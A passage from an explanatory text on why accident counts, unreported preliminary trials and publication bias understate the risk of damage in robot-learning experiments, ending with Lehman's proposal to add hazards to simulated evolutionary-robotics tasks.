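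These precautions make it hard to judge a certificate from the number of accidents. If a tether catches a walking robot, a fall that would have broken it becomes a harmless trial with a low score. If a person presses the stop button just before a collision, the collision is not counted. The safety record then reflects the combined effect of the controller, the filter and the safeguards, so engineers cannot rely on it once they remove the tether or the person supervising.

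A log of every operator intervention would help identify unsafe controllers that an accident count misses. Suppose a robot completes 30 trials without damage, but the operator stops it three times. If all three stops were necessary, the filter accepted three unsafe controllers. Some stops will be false alarms, so the log should also include the sensor data from just before each stop. The effect of a tether also needs checking, because its weight and pull can change how the robot moves.

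Published results can also leave out failures before the main experiment. Researchers often need preliminary trials to choose a safety threshold, a length scale or a penalty. If a robot breaks during these trials, they may repair it, choose more cautious settings and report only the run that follows. That run can be a fair test of the final settings, but it understates the risk of damage for another laboratory, which has to find settings for its own machine.

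Whole experiments can go unreported in the same way, because Lehman thinks robot damage is unlikely to seem important enough to publish. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a method in 30 trials, and every trial has a 5% risk of failure. About four laboratories will have no failures. If only those four publish, readers see 120 trials without a failure and may conclude that the failure rate is below 2.5%, half its true value.

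Lehman proposes that researchers in evolutionary robotics add dangers to their standard simulated tasks, such as deep holes in a maze or fragile and valuable objects. Researchers could then compare search methods by the number of simulated robots each one loses, without breaking real ones. The results would not show how often real machines break. Measuring that would require reports that include the broken robots, the preliminary trials and the times when someone had to step in.
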